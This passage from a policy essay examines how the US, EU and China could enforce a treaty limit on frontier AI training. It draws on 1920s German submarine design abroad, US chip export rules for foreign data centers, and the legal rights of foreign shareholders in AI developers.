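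Still, the act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The boundary is not entirely clear, because some duties to assess and reduce risk apply while the largest models are being developed, and a developer that plans to sell in Europe has reason to be careful during training. But a company could continue training a model if it gave up European customers or kept the model for its own use outside Europe. The Commission's strongest threat is to exclude a model from a large and wealthy market. An American developer might well change its plans to avoid that, but it could also choose not to.

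### What China can require

China also regulates AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose chatbot or similar service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file information about its algorithms with the internet regulator. Officials can order changes or suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the filing system alone would not stop a training run.

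Chinese officials have other ways to restrain developers. They can review foreign deals under controls on investment and technology exports, and in January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Limits on travel and foreign sales help keep expertise in China, but they don't require anyone there to train fewer models. They could even lead to more training in China if talented people have fewer places to go.

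In practice, the Chinese government could probably stop a training run more easily than the American government. A Chinese developer that received an instruction from senior officials would be unlikely to sue, even though Chinese law allows companies to challenge many administrative decisions. But the American government would have trouble relying on an unpublished instruction, which the Chinese government could also reverse without announcing it.

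### The developers' proposals of 30 November

In June Anthropic had accepted a government power to block unsafe deployments. On 30 November its chief executive asked for a power over training as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for US legislation:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before releasing it, and also when they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
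- A government agency or an approved outside body would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, officials could stop its release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access close to an employee's.
- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Officials could extend the wait.
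- Models would have to meet safety and security standards that rose with their capabilities, and officials could block the training or deployment of one that fell short.

This list follows Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own code, design and training without human involvement. A developer could keep training, but its researchers would have time to study each model before using it to build another. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security research after checking that this is safe.

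Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay no government can enforce. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company may wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready, and it is continuing small-scale research in the meantime.

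Amodei still regards a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection is strongest against a pause by one country. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The question is fair because a treaty would be an attempt to arrange such a pause. Amodei also objects because he expects AI to bring great benefits and believes developers can build it safely, and these reasons would apply to a joint pause too.

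Mowshowitz also doubts that tests and audits would be very effective. He thinks a determined company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed little, and he says developers have given outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Under Amodei's plan, officials would need reliable evidence of danger before they could stop a training run, so uninformative reports and limited access would weaken that power too.

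Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI can surpass people. They suggested requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behavior. The limits could rise as safeguards improved.

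OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct next piece a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

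Perplexity has some problems as a unit for a treaty. Companies divide text into different pieces, so their raw scores are not directly comparable, and a model trained on the test text will score too well. The naval powers faced a simpler version of this problem in 1922, when they had to agree on how to define a ship's displacement before a 35,000-ton limit meant anything. A developer can also measure perplexity only after the model has been at least partly trained, but can estimate FLOP before training begins.

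The two companies also addressed different audiences. Amodei asked Congress for laws, while OpenAI proposed common industry standards and called on other leading developers to share its commitment never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control. According to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, OpenAI wants those standards partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind competitors. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies therefore have a commercial reason to want rivals to face the same limits, but that doesn't make the limits a bad idea.

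### What a promise about training would still need

Amodei's proposal would fill the largest gap in American law by letting officials stop a training run. But like the FRONTIER Act, it would let them act only on grounds of safety or security. To enforce a limit set by treaty, they would also need a rule like the one Britain adopted in 1922, which made the treaty itself the ground for refusing a licence.

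The government would also have to know about a run in time to stop it. Since the end of Biden's reporting rule, no general federal rule has required developers to announce large training runs in advance. Amodei's first principle or a notification rule like the EU's would help, but either would need a deadline before the computation starts. Notice given two weeks after a developer crosses a threshold helps a government supervise a product but comes too late to prevent its development.

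A treaty would have to cover every developer in the country, whereas the Fable order named two models from one company. If the government had stopped Anthropic's training in June, OpenAI and Google could have continued, and the country's AI development might have slowed very little.

Another government would want to know how long the restraint would last. Lutnick imposed the June order on a Friday afternoon and dropped it 18 days later, and neither step needed a vote in Congress. A country that had stopped its own training in return would have had almost no warning that the order was about to end.

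## Work moved abroad: German submarine design and AI data centers

In July 1922 Captain Elliot asked the Commons to imagine German engineers building warships in Spain. Two weeks later, three German shipbuilders founded Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), a Dutch company that later designed submarines for yards in the Netherlands, Finland and Spain. Germany had promised the Allies that it would have no submarines. When it started building them openly in 1935, it already had tested designs and people who knew how to use them.

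### What the Treaty of Versailles prohibited

Article 181 of the 1919 peace treaty excluded submarines from the German fleet, and Article 188 required Germany to hand over or break up the ones it had, including unfinished boats. Article 191 prohibited "the construction or acquisition of any submarine, even for commercial purposes" in Germany. These clauses appear with official notes in the US State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*.

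The treaty articles reprinted in the US State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* also restricted private industry. Under Article 168, only factories approved by the Allies could make arms, and Germany had to close every other establishment for the "manufacture, preparation, storage or design" of war material. Article 170 banned arms imports and the manufacture of arms for foreign countries. Germany passed a law in December 1920 to carry out the trade bans, so it had some legal power over its arms companies.

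Article 191 banned submarines only "in Germany", so it did not cover those built elsewhere. Article 190 had no such territorial limit. It forbade Germany to construct or acquire any warship except permitted replacements for its remaining surface ships. The German government therefore had no right to order a submarine from a Spanish yard. The treaty was much less clear about whether a German company could help a Dutch yard build one for Turkey.

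Even the Washington Treaty's jurisdiction clause would not have clearly covered German engineers who designed a foreign navy's submarine in a foreign office.

### From drawings to trained crews

The founders of IvS were AG Vulcan, AG Weser and Germaniawerft, which belonged to the arms company Krupp. Its technical director, Hans Techel, had run submarine design at Germaniawerft.

At first, little of the work moved abroad. IvS was legally Dutch from 1922, but its managers stayed at Germaniawerft in Kiel until 1925, when eleven of them transferred to The Hague. Engineers also seem to have done design work in the founders' offices in Germany. On a broad reading of Article 168, this work was illegal wherever the company was registered.

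| Boats | Builder | Buyer | What German engineers gained | Later German type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boats, 1927 | Fijenoord, Rotterdam | Turkey | Practice in turning a wartime design into new boats | No direct successor |
| Three Vetehinen-class boats, from 1927 | Crichton-Vulcan, Turku | Finland | Experience with a larger boat | Type VII |
| E-1, 1929–30 | Echevarrieta, Cádiz | Meant for Spain, sold to Turkey in 1935 | Training for technicians and a test of new torpedo tubes | Type I, and partly Type VII |
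| Vesikko, 1931–33 | Crichton-Vulcan, Turku | Finland | Trials of a small coastal boat | Type II |

The Turkish boats were the least ambitious. IvS adapted them from the UB III, a German submarine from World War I, so the project mainly kept an experienced design team together and gave it a finished product to learn from.

The Spanish boat, E-1, involved more new technology. When a submarine fired a torpedo, a large bubble of air normally rose to the surface and gave away its position. E-1 had tubes designed to prevent this. Engineers could design such tubes on paper, but they needed a real submarine to test them at sea.

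IvS's contracts reportedly let its staff help choose and train the buyers' crews and take part in sea trials. Many of the staff had served in the German navy, which had no submarines for them to practice on. Vesikko was launched in May 1933 but did not enter Finnish service until January 1936, which left more than two and a half years for trials.

In 1933 the German navy opened a submarine school in Kiel but called it an anti-submarine school. It also secretly collected submarine parts there so that construction could begin quickly once the order came. On 18 June 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany have a submarine fleet of up to 45 percent of Britain's by tonnage. The small Type II was based on Vesikko, and the larger Type I on E-1.

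Germany's rivals also benefited from the work. The Soviet navy adapted E-1 for its own S class and began building the first two boats in Leningrad in December 1934, with German engines and batteries. In 1945 an S-class boat, S-13, sank the German transport Wilhelm Gustloff. Once IvS had sold a design, neither the company nor the German government could control who used it.

### Captain Lohmann's secret fund

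In early 1923 Captain Walter Lohmann, head of the German navy's transport division, took charge of the navy's money for secret projects, some of which violated the Treaty of Versailles. According to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a study based largely on captured German records, he had nearly $30 million to spend. At least $25 million of it came from selling warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap under the same treaty.

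This source of money also weakened the German parliament, the Reichstag. Unlike the US Navy, Lohmann didn't need a vote to spend most of his money. He chose his only auditor, who had no authority to question what he spent the money on.

Lohmann subsidized IvS, which kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy company called Mentor Bilanz. In 1926 he and Captain Wilhelm Canaris, later Germany's military intelligence chief, arranged for the yard in Cádiz to build the boat that became E-1. He also paid for military aircraft prototypes, pilot training and motor torpedo boats.

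Lohmann then tried to replenish the fund by going into business. One company was supposed to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another to sell German bacon to the British. His largest failure was Phoebus, a film company. He gave it more than $2.5 million in five grants, over twice its capital, and told his superiors about only one of them. On 8 and 9 August 1927, Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the Berliner Tageblatt, exposed the navy's support for Phoebus.

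Wenkel thought the navy was trying to help the political right and apparently did not know about the submarines. The government wanted to keep the submarines secret, so it pressured his newspaper, and Chancellor Wilhelm Marx asked party leaders to stay quiet. The defense minister and the head of the navy lost their posts. Lohmann had to retire on a reduced pension but avoided a court-martial, which might have revealed the treaty violations.

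Ernst Schneller, a Communist deputy, told the Reichstag that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. He was right about that, but he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a plan to attack the Soviet Union. The mainstream German press ignored him.

The cabinet then took over the secret program instead of ending it, and set up a commission to approve every secret military project. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office. The secret naval budget rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. The CIA study describes these later operations as considerably larger than Lohmann's. That is hard to reconcile with the $30 million he had received over about four years, unless his business ventures had used up much of it.

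### Were the companies escaping the state?

The shipbuilders had their own reasons to go abroad. The treaty had ended the submarine work that kept German yards busy during the war. The three companies founded IvS about six months before Lohmann took over the secret fund, and they found foreign customers for its designs. On these facts alone, IvS would be a case of private companies moving out of their government's reach.

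A government would probably try to stop companies that were escaping its control. The German government had plenty of opportunities to do so, because the parent companies, their shipyards, many of the engineers and the bank that handled Lohmann's payments were all in Germany. The navy instead used this influence to support IvS.

The German navy later boasted about the work in a secret history, The Fight of the Navy against Versailles, written by a Captain Schüssler and produced by the naval high command in 1937. Prosecutors used it at the Nuremberg trials, and Harvard Law School's archive of the trial documents indexes it under secret submarine construction abroad on the navy's behalf from 1927 to 1931. In a passage reproduced by The Holocaust History Project, the preface praises the navy for having "found ways and means" to lay the basis for rearmament. Schüssler was writing for a regime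 that was proud of defying the treaty, so he may have exaggerated the navy's foresight, but the records from the 1920s support his main point.

Admiral Erich Raeder, who led the navy from 1928, told his interrogators that it had always aimed "to fulfill the word of the Versailles Treaty". At the trial he denied that the submarine work broke the treaty. His lawyer objected that the meaning of Article 191 was a legal question, but the judges let the cross-examination continue, according to the transcript at Harvard Law School.

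Raeder's defense is strongest for the Turkish boats, which a foreign government bought from a foreign yard. It is much weaker for E-1, because the German navy used its secret fund to arrange for that boat, and Article 190 banned Germany from constructing or acquiring extra warships anywhere.

The evidence therefore better fits a state using private companies as cover than companies escaping state control. The companies gained too, and the navy probably couldn't have moved so early without them. But stronger powers over private industry would not have made Germany keep its promise, because the people who would have used those powers were paying for the submarines. In 1931 a German court sentenced the journalist Walter Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for revealing that the armed forces were secretly building up an air force.

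### Why the host countries allowed it

The Netherlands, Finland and Spain had not signed the Treaty of Versailles, so they had no duty under it to stop German engineers. They could lawfully own and build submarines. The Washington Treaty didn't bind them either, and the boats didn't come close to any limit it set.

They also benefited from the arrangement. Finland acquired a submarine force, and the Rotterdam yard won export orders. The Dutch government raised some legal questions before IvS opened in The Hague but let the company in, and the Dutch navy later used the company's help in designing battlecruisers.

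Britain and France had more reason to object, but the German foreign ministry's files contain no sign that either embassy raised the Lohmann affair. According to the CIA study, it is more likely that London and Paris chose to ignore the affair than that their intelligence services missed it. This is a guess about motives, because the study was written without the British and French diplomatic reports. By 1935 Britain preferred to negotiate a limit on German submarines rather than insist on the ban.

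To stop IvS, the Allies would have had to persuade three neutral governments to give up useful business, and there is little evidence that they tried.

### Renting chips in another country

AI companies can also move work abroad, and some of it is already there. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have researchers in Europe. The largest computers have been more concentrated. In a January 2025 discussion on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich said the big American developers still did most of their training in the United States.

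Chinese companies have had more reason to use computers abroad, because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. They could still rent time on the same chips in another country without bringing any into China. The customer sends its data and code over the internet, the data center runs the computation, and the customer downloads the result.

Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said in the same discussion that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was among the top cloud customers of Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

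US rules left this possible for years. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted the export of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule didn't specify whether this covered a data center in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

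In May 2025 BIS partly changed its position, warning that supplying chips to a data center that trained models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited weapons or military intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It also stopped enforcing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of the most advanced models. A Chinese company with an ordinary commercial project could still rent chips in a data center abroad.

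### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule meant to end this, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it knows the center will provide large amounts of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea.

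The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that, 750 chips perform roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need a little over a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

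A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between connected sites, because BIS adds together data centers that share workloads. The rule may not cover a company that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Those chips would be poorly suited to training one large model together, but the company could use them for many smaller experiments.

Lohmann's dummy company would have more trouble under this rule than it had in the 1920s. Data centers must find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a middleman who trains models for a restricted company. If a data center won't provide the information, the supplier must assume the worst. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

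The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data center needs permission to start serving restricted customers with chips it already owns. Data centers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.

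BIS may have gone beyond its legal authority. The export control statute clearly covers goods, software and technology, but a data center that rents out computing power keeps all three. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked Congress for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says its 2023 rule had prohibited these rentals all along, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. However, the limits on court review that protected the Fable order may protect this rule too.

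The United States has put much more pressure on host countries than the Allies put on the Dutch. Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, and the Commerce Department has threatened trade restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia earns money from these data centers, as Rotterdam did from submarines, but can't build more without American technology.

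Global Times (2026) reported that China objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule restricts a rival without promising it anything. It would not stop an American company from training a model in Malaysia. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new licences for the five countries if they report every month.

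### What could move during a pause

If the United States promised to pause large training runs on its territory, some parts of an AI developer's work would move abroad much faster than others. The times below are rough estimates.

| Part of the work | Time to move | What the US government could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | Hours | The company, and the American chips that run the model |
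| Training on existing foreign data centers | Days to months, depending on free capacity | The data center, through rules on its chips |
| Researchers | Weeks to months | Their American employer |
| New data centers | Usually years | New chip exports, and later the use of the chips |

The model itself is the easiest part to move. A trillion weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training, might fill two terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send that file abroad in less than half an hour. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the most advanced weights, but the government never enforced it and formally rescinded it along with the November changes. Commerce could still restrict a particular model, as it did with Fable 5.

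Computing power is hard to move abroad. A developer would have to find tens of thousands of suitable chips that other customers weren't using, or wait for a new data center. German shipbuilders could move their work more easily, because an ordinary foreign yard could build a submarine from their drawings.

The promise should therefore cover training by or for American companies anywhere, as well as training on American territory. Congress could write that into law. BIS could enforce it through chips, using the November rule as a model, by requiring a licence for training above a set size as it now requires one for serving Chinese customers. BIS would need clearer legal authority, and the exemption for American companies would have to end. From the start, the monthly reports would help officials see where American companies had put their chips.

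Few other governments could do this. If China promised to limit training, it could order ByteDance to comply, but it could not control the chips in a Malaysian data center. The United States might have a better chance than China of detecting that kind of evasion, provided the data centers kept honest records.

Chip controls would restrict research much less. A small team abroad could test new training methods on a few hundred chips, well below any likely treaty limit, and the developer could use the results as soon as the pause ended. IvS did something similar for the German navy. If the home government quietly wanted its companies to keep their lead, it might help pay for the team.

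## Foreign shareholders in AI developers

In 1907 two British arms companies, Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth, helped found Japan Steel Works. They each put up a quarter of the capital, and a Hokkaido coal company put up the other half. According to Asia Sentinel's *One Steel Mill Holds Key to the Nuclear Revival* (2008), the steelworks' main purpose was to make gun barrels for the Japanese navy.

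The British shares don't seem to have constrained either government. Britain could sign the Washington Treaty without giving up the shares, because the treaty did not limit guns sold without a ship. The Japanese navy was the company's main customer and had its own gun factory at Kure, so if the British owners had objected to an order, they would probably have lost it. After 1931 the company concentrated even more on guns and heavy forgings, according to The Shashi's *Divesting steelmaking and mining, and retreating to the forge (1931)*. It later forged the 18-inch guns of the battleship Yamato, which were two inches larger in bore than the naval treaties had ever allowed.

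This is an imperfect test, since neither government tried to stop the company's work. The British firms' knowledge of how to make heavy guns was also probably worth more to Japan than their money, and a shareholder can't take back knowledge it has shared by selling its shares.

### The main foreign holdings

Foreign investors own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the sizes of many stakes are not public. Anthropic's prospectus does not name most investors who hold less than 5 percent, according to Asianet Newsable, so information on the size of their stakes comes mainly from press reports. Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* lists three state-backed funds in the company's $30 billion round of early 2026: Singapore's GIC and Temasek, and the United Arab Emirates' MGX. Qatar's fund joined an earlier round in September 2025, according to Asianet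 Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, holds the largest foreign stake. It made its last $10 billion payment to OpenAI in October 2026, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). The main Saudi holding began as an investment in xAI by Humain, a state-backed AI company. Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Humain's shares became SpaceX shares when SpaceX took over xAI.

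| Investor | Developer | Reported amount | Date | Votes | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | More than $4.5 billion | 2025–26 | At most a small minority | None reported |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Not public | Early 2026 | At most a small minority | None reported |
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | Not public | Early 2026 | At most a small minority | None reported |
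| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Not public | September 2025 | At most a small minority | None reported |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | $64.6 billion for about 13 percent | By October 2026 | No power to elect directors | None of its own |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | $3 billion | February 2026 | At most a small minority | None reported |
| Qatar Investment Authority and MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Not public | January 2026 | At most a small minority | None reported |

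Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI, but xAI's merger with SpaceX left Humain with a tiny share of a much larger company. Haqqin.az's *Саудовцы вложат миллиарды в стартап Маска* puts that share at 0.24 percent.

A foreign shareholder that opposed a halt in training might try to vote against it, use its position to learn the developer's secrets, sue for its losses, or get its own government to apply pressure. A larger stake helps much more with some of these than with others.

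### Voting against a halt

Anthropic has separated ownership from control more thoroughly than most listed companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes five classes of shares:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each and a claim on profits.
- Class N shares, which go mainly to business partners, have the same claim on profits but no ordinary vote.
- The single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits.
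- The single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, elect and remove a majority of the board.
- Class E shares give employees votes on a few matters and no claim on profits.

The Class A shares together therefore have 49.9 percent of the general vote, so a fund that owned 1 percent of them would have about half a percent. The general vote fills only three of the seven board seats, and Zinner notes that the founders can win all three with their one share. Any four founders can decide how to vote that share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The trust fills the other four seats, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

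A foreign fund could gain some votes by buying Class N shares from a supplier, because these shares generally convert to Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them. The founders would still have their 50.1 percent of the votes.

OpenAI gives outside shareholders even less say over the board. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In October 2025 the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. Bracy (2026) writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation's power comes from a separate special share, so it could sell its whole 26 percent and still choose the board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, the heads of the Brazilian bank Nubank and the American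 bank BNY Mellon, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that, according to Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. This duty could help a government, because a director who stopped a dangerous training run would not have to weigh SoftBank's losses. It is less clear that the duty would cover a halt ordered for diplomatic reasons if the directors thought the model was safe.

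Elon Musk controls 85 percent of the vote at SpaceX, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Insiders' shares have ten votes each and public shares have one. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman.

None of the foreign investors could outvote the people who control these companies. The investors probably wouldn't get a vote on a halt anyway, since managers and directors normally decide what a company trains. But for the same reasons, shareholders who wanted a developer to obey the government could not force the founders or Musk to comply.

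### Learning secrets, and the review of foreign investment

Shares give an investor little access to technical secrets. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, but these are mostly minutes and accounts. A business partner may learn much more. Humain and xAI plan to jointly build more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity and offer xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia, according to Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment*. Humain would probably learn more from running the data centers than from its shares.

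The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases that might threaten national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to private technical information.

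CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it or order the investor to sell. The courts can't overrule the president's decision, though they can insist on a fair process. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the company should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

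These rules encourage foreign funds to buy shares that carry little influence, because passive investors are more likely to avoid a review. But the rules concern who owns a developer, so they would be of little use in halting training. If the president forced GIC to sell its Anthropic shares, Anthropic could carry on training as before.

### Suing for losses in American courts

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, including property owned by foreigners. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned two ships that an American yard was building for a Russian company. In Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States (1931), the Supreme Court ruled that the company was entitled to compensation.

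A halt in training would be harder to present as a taking, because the government would be restricting how a developer used its computers rather than seizing them. Courts usually judge such restrictions by the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of action the government took. The precedents favor the government. During the Second World War it ordered gold mines to close so that miners could do more essential work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation. In 2002 the Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

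Shareholders face a further obstacle because any claim would normally belong to the developer. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Starr International, a large shareholder in the insurer AIG, over the terms of the government's 2008 rescue. It held that the claim belonged to AIG.

Anthropic also warned its investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning concerned Anthropic's own decisions, not orders from Washington, but an investor who accepted that risk would struggle to argue that it had expected uninterrupted training.

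### A twelve-month halt: the Singaporean claim

Suppose the US government, with authorization from Congress, orders every developer in the country to stop training frontier models for twelve months as part of an agreement with China. A Singaporean state fund owns $10 billion of Anthropic shares, and the halt cuts their price by 30 percent, a paper loss of $3 billion.

The US–Singapore Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 2004, lets investors from each country bring claims against the other's government before an international tribunal. It protects shares as well as factories and land, and it covers investments by the state itself. The fund could try three arguments:

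- The halt expropriated its investment. This looks weak, because the fund would still own shares worth $7 billion. Letters exchanged with the agreement also state that nondiscriminatory rules to protect public welfare will rarely count as indirect expropriation.
- The United States failed to treat it fairly. The agreement guarantees only the minimum treatment that customary international law requires, and tribunals have usually set a high bar for breaking it. The fund's case would be better if officials had promised that there would be no halt.
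- The United States discriminated against it. A halt that covered every developer would not do that. But if Washington compensated American shareholders and left out foreign ones, this could become the fund's best argument.

The United States would probably object that the halt harmed Anthropic and that a minority shareholder can't claim for the company's loss. Tribunals have not always accepted this argument. In 2004, a tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement let GAMI, an American company that owned about 14 percent of a Mexican sugar company, bring its own claim against Mexico, although GAMI lost the case.

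The fund's biggest problem would be the agreement's exception for essential security. It lets a government take measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its security or meet its obligations on international peace, which leaves most of the judgment to the government. A halt agreed with a rival to reduce a shared danger could well qualify, especially if officials had given that reason from the start. Later American agreements with Peru and South Korea go further by requiring a tribunal to accept the exception once a government invokes it. The Singapore agreement has no such requirement, so a tribunal might at least check whether the US government had acted in good faith.

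The fund could not use the treaty to keep Anthropic's training running. It would have to wait six months after the order before filing a claim, and a tribunal could not suspend the order. These cases usually take years, so the halt would be over long before any award. If the fund won, the United States would owe it at most around $3 billion plus interest in this example, and the amount might be much smaller if the share price had recovered.

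Still, $3 billion is a real cost, and several funds might sue. The total bill would stay manageable because most shareholders have no such treaty. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, roughly where Anthropic listed, a 30 percent fall would cost all its shareholders $420 billion. American shareholders would have only weak claims under the Constitution. A foreign fund can therefore have more legal rights against the US government than an American pension fund with the same shares.

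### The same halt for Emirati and Japanese investors

The United Arab Emirates has no investment treaty with the United States, so MGX would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment for compensation and would face the same difficulties as any other shareholder. It would also have to show that Americans can bring similar claims against the Emirati government, because US law requires this of foreign claimants in the court that hears large claims of this kind.

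MGX might try to gain protection under Singapore's treaty with the United States by moving its shares to a company in Singapore. The treaty lets the United States deny protection to a foreign-owned company that does no substantial business there. Moving the shares once a halt was foreseeable would be riskier. In 2015 a tribunal threw out Philip Morris's challenge to Australia's plain packaging law because the tobacco company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary to bring the case when it could already foresee the dispute.

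Japan has no agreement that would let SoftBank take the United States to arbitration, but a 1953 friendship treaty forbids either country to take the property of the other's companies without prompt and just compensation. Only the Japanese government could enforce the treaty, by suing the United States at the International Court of Justice. SoftBank would also have to establish which of its companies the treaty protected. It made its 2025 investments in OpenAI through a separate fund, according to ChannelNews' *Sofbank finalise son investissement de 40 milliards de dollars dans OpenAI*.

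The security exception in the 1953 treaty gives Washington less discretion than the one in Singapore's agreement. It covers measures "necessary" for security and does not leave that judgment to the government taking them. The International Court of Justice decided for itself whether measures were necessary when it ruled on similar clauses in American treaties with Nicaragua and Iran. Japan might therefore have a better legal argument than Singapore, but it seems very unlikely to take its main military ally to court over a temporary fall in the value of SoftBank's shares.

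A private complaint from Tokyo is much more plausible. GIC, Temasek, MGX and Qatar's fund would get their governments' attention even more easily, because they all invest state money. Their governments could threaten to invest less in the United States, though Washington could threaten them too, since it controls the supply of advanced chips. Foreign pressure might persuade a president not to order a halt, or to end one early, but the decision would still be the president's.

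Foreign shareholders can therefore make a lawful halt more expensive but cannot block it. But if a president ordered a halt without clear authority from Congress, the developer could ask an American court to suspend it, and no foreign shareholder would need to take part.

### Shareholders who also supply chips, data centers or power

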